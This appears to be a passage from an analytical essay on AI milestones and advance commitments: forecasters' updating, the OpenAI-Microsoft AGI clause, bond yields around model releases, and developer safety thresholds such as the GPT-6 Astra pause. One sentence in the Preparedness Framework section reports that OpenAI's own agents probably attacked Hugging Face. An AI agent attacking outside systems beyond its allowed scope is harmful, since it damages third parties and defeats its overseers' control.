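Most of the questions from 2023 don't resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from then on whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted they would. The study appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

One of the original questions was whether an AI system would forecast better than a team of superforecasters by 2030. The concerned gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the best model did worse than superforecasters on the institute's own test, with an error score of 0.101 against their 0.081. That doesn't resolve the question, which specifies a different test. Good Judgment, a company that works with many of the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute had summarised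 them as "bullish" about AI overtaking them when its full report was more nuanced.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, were off by ten years and the experts by five. But no one had recorded how an early gold should change the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, so it is impossible to say whether the sceptics failed to learn from it.

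The institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly answer questions about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty for the other half.

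In spring 2026 the panel estimated when general AI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines general AI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

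A majority of the panel decides how the question resolves, so the forecasts cover both what AI will do and whether experts will acknowledge it. Someone could be sure that general AI will arrive this century and still answer 80% because they share Yudkowsky's doubt that people will ever agree on it. This distinction had already caused trouble on an earlier question. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute mishandled a forecast of what the panel would say and later revised its report.

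The same survey shows a benchmark moving faster than the panel expected. Panellists predicted the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year, less than three weeks after the survey opened. Panellists gave their dates for general AI in the same survey, so their answers can't show whether the result changed those dates.

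There is better evidence on how people's views of AI's overall importance changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the average moved as follows:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
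|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters started lower and moved further. In the 2023 study, most of the convergence was expected to come from worried people, who would become less worried if nothing happened. Here both groups moved up during a period of rapid progress. But the public moved so little that the gap between them and the experts widened.

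These averages don't show how individual forecasts changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. One point on the scale is the distance between electricity and agriculture, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds considerably. The survey also can't separate the effect of benchmark results from that of using the models or reading about them.

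Some forecasters who already expected fast progress have moved their dates earlier, as the panel has on average. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from a group that models when AI will replace human programmers, reports slightly shorter timelines, though the group also changed its model. If both camps move their dates earlier at a similar rate, they will still disagree even though each is responding to the evidence.

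The institute could use the panel to test advance commitments. Before METR's next result, it could ask each member how an eight-hour horizon would change their forecast date for general AI, then ask for the date again once a model reached that horizon. The median expert expects a model to reach it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028, so the two groups already disagree about when it will happen. Their answers would show whether they also disagree about what it implies for the timing of general AI.

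## What investors, developers and governments did when milestones were reached

Some investors, developers and governments have put in writing what they would do if AI reached a stated milestone. They have more to lose by ignoring a milestone than the forecasters on the institute's panel, who risk little more than embarrassment. For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which the milestone was general AI itself.

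### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI offered to license Microsoft some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved general AI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of this clause through its later versions. The original 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026), the two companies had defined general AI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

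That definition came without a test. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached general AI. OpenAI would then keep the system for itself, so it had a financial reason to declare general AI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to deny that it had been reached.

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed to define general AI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved it only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes a report of this by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

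A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a very capable system and keep it off the market. The wording also referred to the *ability* to generate the profits, so before the money came in, someone would still have had to judge whether a system had that ability.

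The profit threshold for general AI may also have been rising if it followed Microsoft's target return, regardless of progress in AI. California Insider reports from the trial that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 put that target at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Five 20% increases would bring it to about $229 billion before inflation.

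Nobody invoked the clause, but it still affected both companies. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm so it could eventually sell shares to the public, and it needed Microsoft's approval. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the clause removed.

The compromise of October 2025 kept the milestone. OpenAI would still declare that it had been reached, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Much less now depended on the panel's decision, and the companies amended the agreement again six months later. The table compares the announcements in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

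| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after general AI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies general AI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies general AI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
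| Judge | Independent panel | Not mentioned |

A lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict under the October version. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would have saved it about $4 billion. Transformer also noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition, and the panel would have faced a similar argument if OpenAI had said the same of its own model.

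In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. The April announcement doesn't mention general AI. It says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this phrase that the clause is no longer in effect. The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried three ways of judging general AI, then settled on calendar dates. OpenAI lists greater predictability as one of the benefits. The switch to dates is fairly strong evidence that investors won't want a contract to depend on general AI as such. It is weaker evidence against narrower milestones, like the trial results that trigger payments to drug developers, because those have a judge whom both sides accept. The clause settled who would own general AI but didn't require anyone to be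 more careful as general AI came closer, so it was never a warning sign in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense.

### Bond yields around model releases

Most investors have never signed a statement about AI, but their trades may show whether AI news changes their expectations. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined whether AI news affected US government bonds. They chose bonds because long-term interest rates depend on what people expect for the whole economy, whereas an AI company's share price can rise because investors expect ordinary profits.

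Leaving out uncertainty, a simple version of the theory is:

yield ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome

Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest. The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. An extreme outcome is one that makes a bond useless to its owner, either because everyone is dead or because everything is so plentiful that money no longer matters. Both possibilities make saving less attractive, so investors who take AI more seriously should push yields up, whether they are excited or frightened. Greater uncertainty about the future pushes yields down, because people save more to be safe.

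The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of that size raises the price by about 2%.

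Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often they produced changes as large. They also corrected for having looked at many bonds. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would come up 3.9% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, and 13.2% of the time with 30 days on either side. A second test, which shifts the yields in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gives 8.0% and 15.0%. These pooled results are suggestive but not overwhelming.

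The results are stronger when the releases are split by how forecasters reacted. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 but did not change significantly around the 13. On the random-dates test, the corrected test figures for the 17 were 0.7% for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer one. The pattern holds when any one release is removed, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing some combinations of two or three releases makes the result insignificant.

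Taken at face value, the model implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points if γ is 2, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If the effects of all 30 releases lasted and added up, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe during a boom in AI investment. In a September 2025 version covering 15 releases, Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 points, about twice as much. The sample and the method both changed between versions, but the gap between the estimates is a reason not to rely on either.

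Other economists accept that yields fell but explain it differently. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means that investors expect less growth. In related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, good news about AI improves the US government's expected finances and makes its bonds safer. The data don't clearly support this explanation, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who already save a lot, and they then buy more bonds. Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

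Investors seem to react early to AI news. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when some outsiders already had access to the model. This fits the earlier point that investors profit by moving before everyone else is convinced. But the reaction would make a poor public alarm, because the theory predicts the same fall in yields whether investors see a smaller risk of extinction or a smaller chance of paradise. Also, nobody had named these releases in advance as signs of general AI. Testing whether advance naming matters would require comparing releases that crossed a published threshold with releases that didn't, and 30 dates would probably be too few.

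### The automated research intern

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced the panel of experts, Altman also promoted a milestone that needed no panel. Asked when general AI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that meant. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented an intermediate goal of a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 that would significantly accelerate human research.

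Over the Labor Day weekend of 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". The goal was a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction.

OpenAI deserves some credit for naming the goal and the date eleven months ahead, when success was not certain. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that Altman had only called the goal "plausible" at the time. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so a system that needed rescuing on every second task could still qualify. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

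The other evidence also comes from inside the company. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A day of running agents isn't necessarily a day of useful research, so the figure may not be equivalent to three extra colleagues for each researcher. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information for *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He knows the work better than outsiders do, but he works for the company that set the goal.

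OpenAI had not attached a planned response to its goal of an automated intern. It confirmed the date for its next goal, March 2028, and continued its work. That same weekend, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay about the growing dangers of faster AI progress, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A company that had agreed beforehand on what to do once it had an automated intern would have had a plan to carry out at that point.

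### Promises tied to capabilities

Developers have made more definite promises about dangerous capabilities than about general AI. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability, and to delaying development or release if those protections aren't ready. In his main example, a developer whose model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get the model to do so.

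People can make such a promise without agreeing on when the capability will appear. A sceptic who thinks it is 30 years away can sign because she expects the promise to require nothing of her until then, and a worried colleague can sign because he expects it to apply next year. The promise becomes difficult to keep when the capability arrives and the protections are expensive.

Anthropic published the first prominent policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of safety levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities grew faster than its ability to protect them.

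The policy changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's third level of protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had made that level's security standard somewhat easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

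Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause whenever its protections were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

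That argument has some force, but the new condition removes the promise where people would most want it. If two companies with policies like Anthropic's are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither will pause, even if both would prefer that both did. If one is two months ahead and needs six months to build its protections, the policy gives it a reason to wait for two months at most. A promise to stop if the other company also stops would address the same worry about competitors, and if both companies made that promise, they could both pause when neither would alone.

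The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

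In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the higher threshold for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

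This response was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it may not have been what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development, and the company restarted its largest run four days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI can reply that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it believed it had done by then. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, tested the model and decided that the safeguards met the standard. Axios had also reported in August that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules, so their wording may have been changing while OpenAI was applying them.

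OpenAI also had a reason to act besides the threshold. In July it had discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The pauses came in the following weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much of the caution was due to the capability level and how much to the attack. The level did give OpenAI a term for its concern, which the company used before it was sure the term applied.

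### Governments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the second promise, which makes no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Unlike the mandatory rules Pachocki called for, the commitments are voluntary, and the signatories choose their own thresholds.

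At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit in France. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, was partly an attempt to revive the idea of agreeing on milestones in advance. More than 200 prominent people signed it, urging governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call gives examples but leaves the choice of lines to governments. Some likely red lines don't depend on milestones. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply however capable the systems were. A rule about models that can copy themselves without permission would depend on a milestone, so it would require a test for that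 ability and someone to judge the results.

By early October 2026, with less than three months left, governments had not reached such an agreement. On 25 September the United States announced a series of talks with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and the Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

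The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. The main trigger is still computing power, which is a good threshold because a developer knows the amount before training starts and can't easily dispute it. But it is a poor milestone because it measures what went into a model, and developers may later get the same abilities with much less computing power.

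California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and respond to them. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. The law therefore attaches a modest penalty to breaking if-then commitments, but it doesn't set any threshold itself. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

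### When a threshold changes

Anthropic's critics say that a promise was never a real commitment if the company can rewrite it just before it becomes hard to keep. Transformer titled its article about version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*. The defence is that nobody could have written a good policy in 2023 for the models of 2026, and that sticking to a bad rule for consistency doesn't make anyone safer.

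Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different changes. A developer may change the threshold because it has learned something about the test or the danger. For example, after audits of SWE-bench Verified found that many of its tasks were faulty, a company that had promised to act at a score of 90% would have been right to replace the test. A developer may also keep the threshold but change the response. That may reflect learning too if a cheaper protection turns out to work as well, but not if the developer has learned only that the promised response would be costly.

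Version 3.0 belongs mostly to the second kind. The dangers hadn't become smaller, and Anthropic didn't claim that a pause would no longer help if everyone joined in. Its reason was competition, but it had competitors in 2023 too. The best defence is that Anthropic made the original pledge hoping that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it knew they had not done so to the extent needed. That was new information, but if Anthropic was relying on this hope, it could have said so in the original pledge. Governments and customers would then have known in 2023 that the promise to pause depended on what others did, and some might have pushed harder for a law.

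Admitting that a promise has lapsed also has some value. If Anthropic had kept the old wording without intending to pause, outsiders would have continued to rely on the promise until Anthropic broke it.

A developer could adopt a fairly simple protection by making stricter rules effective at once but giving six months' notice before weakening any. It then couldn't relax a threshold just as a model was about to cross it. With this notice period, Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard would have come too late to apply to Claude Opus 4. California's rule gives much less protection, because a company can change its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later.
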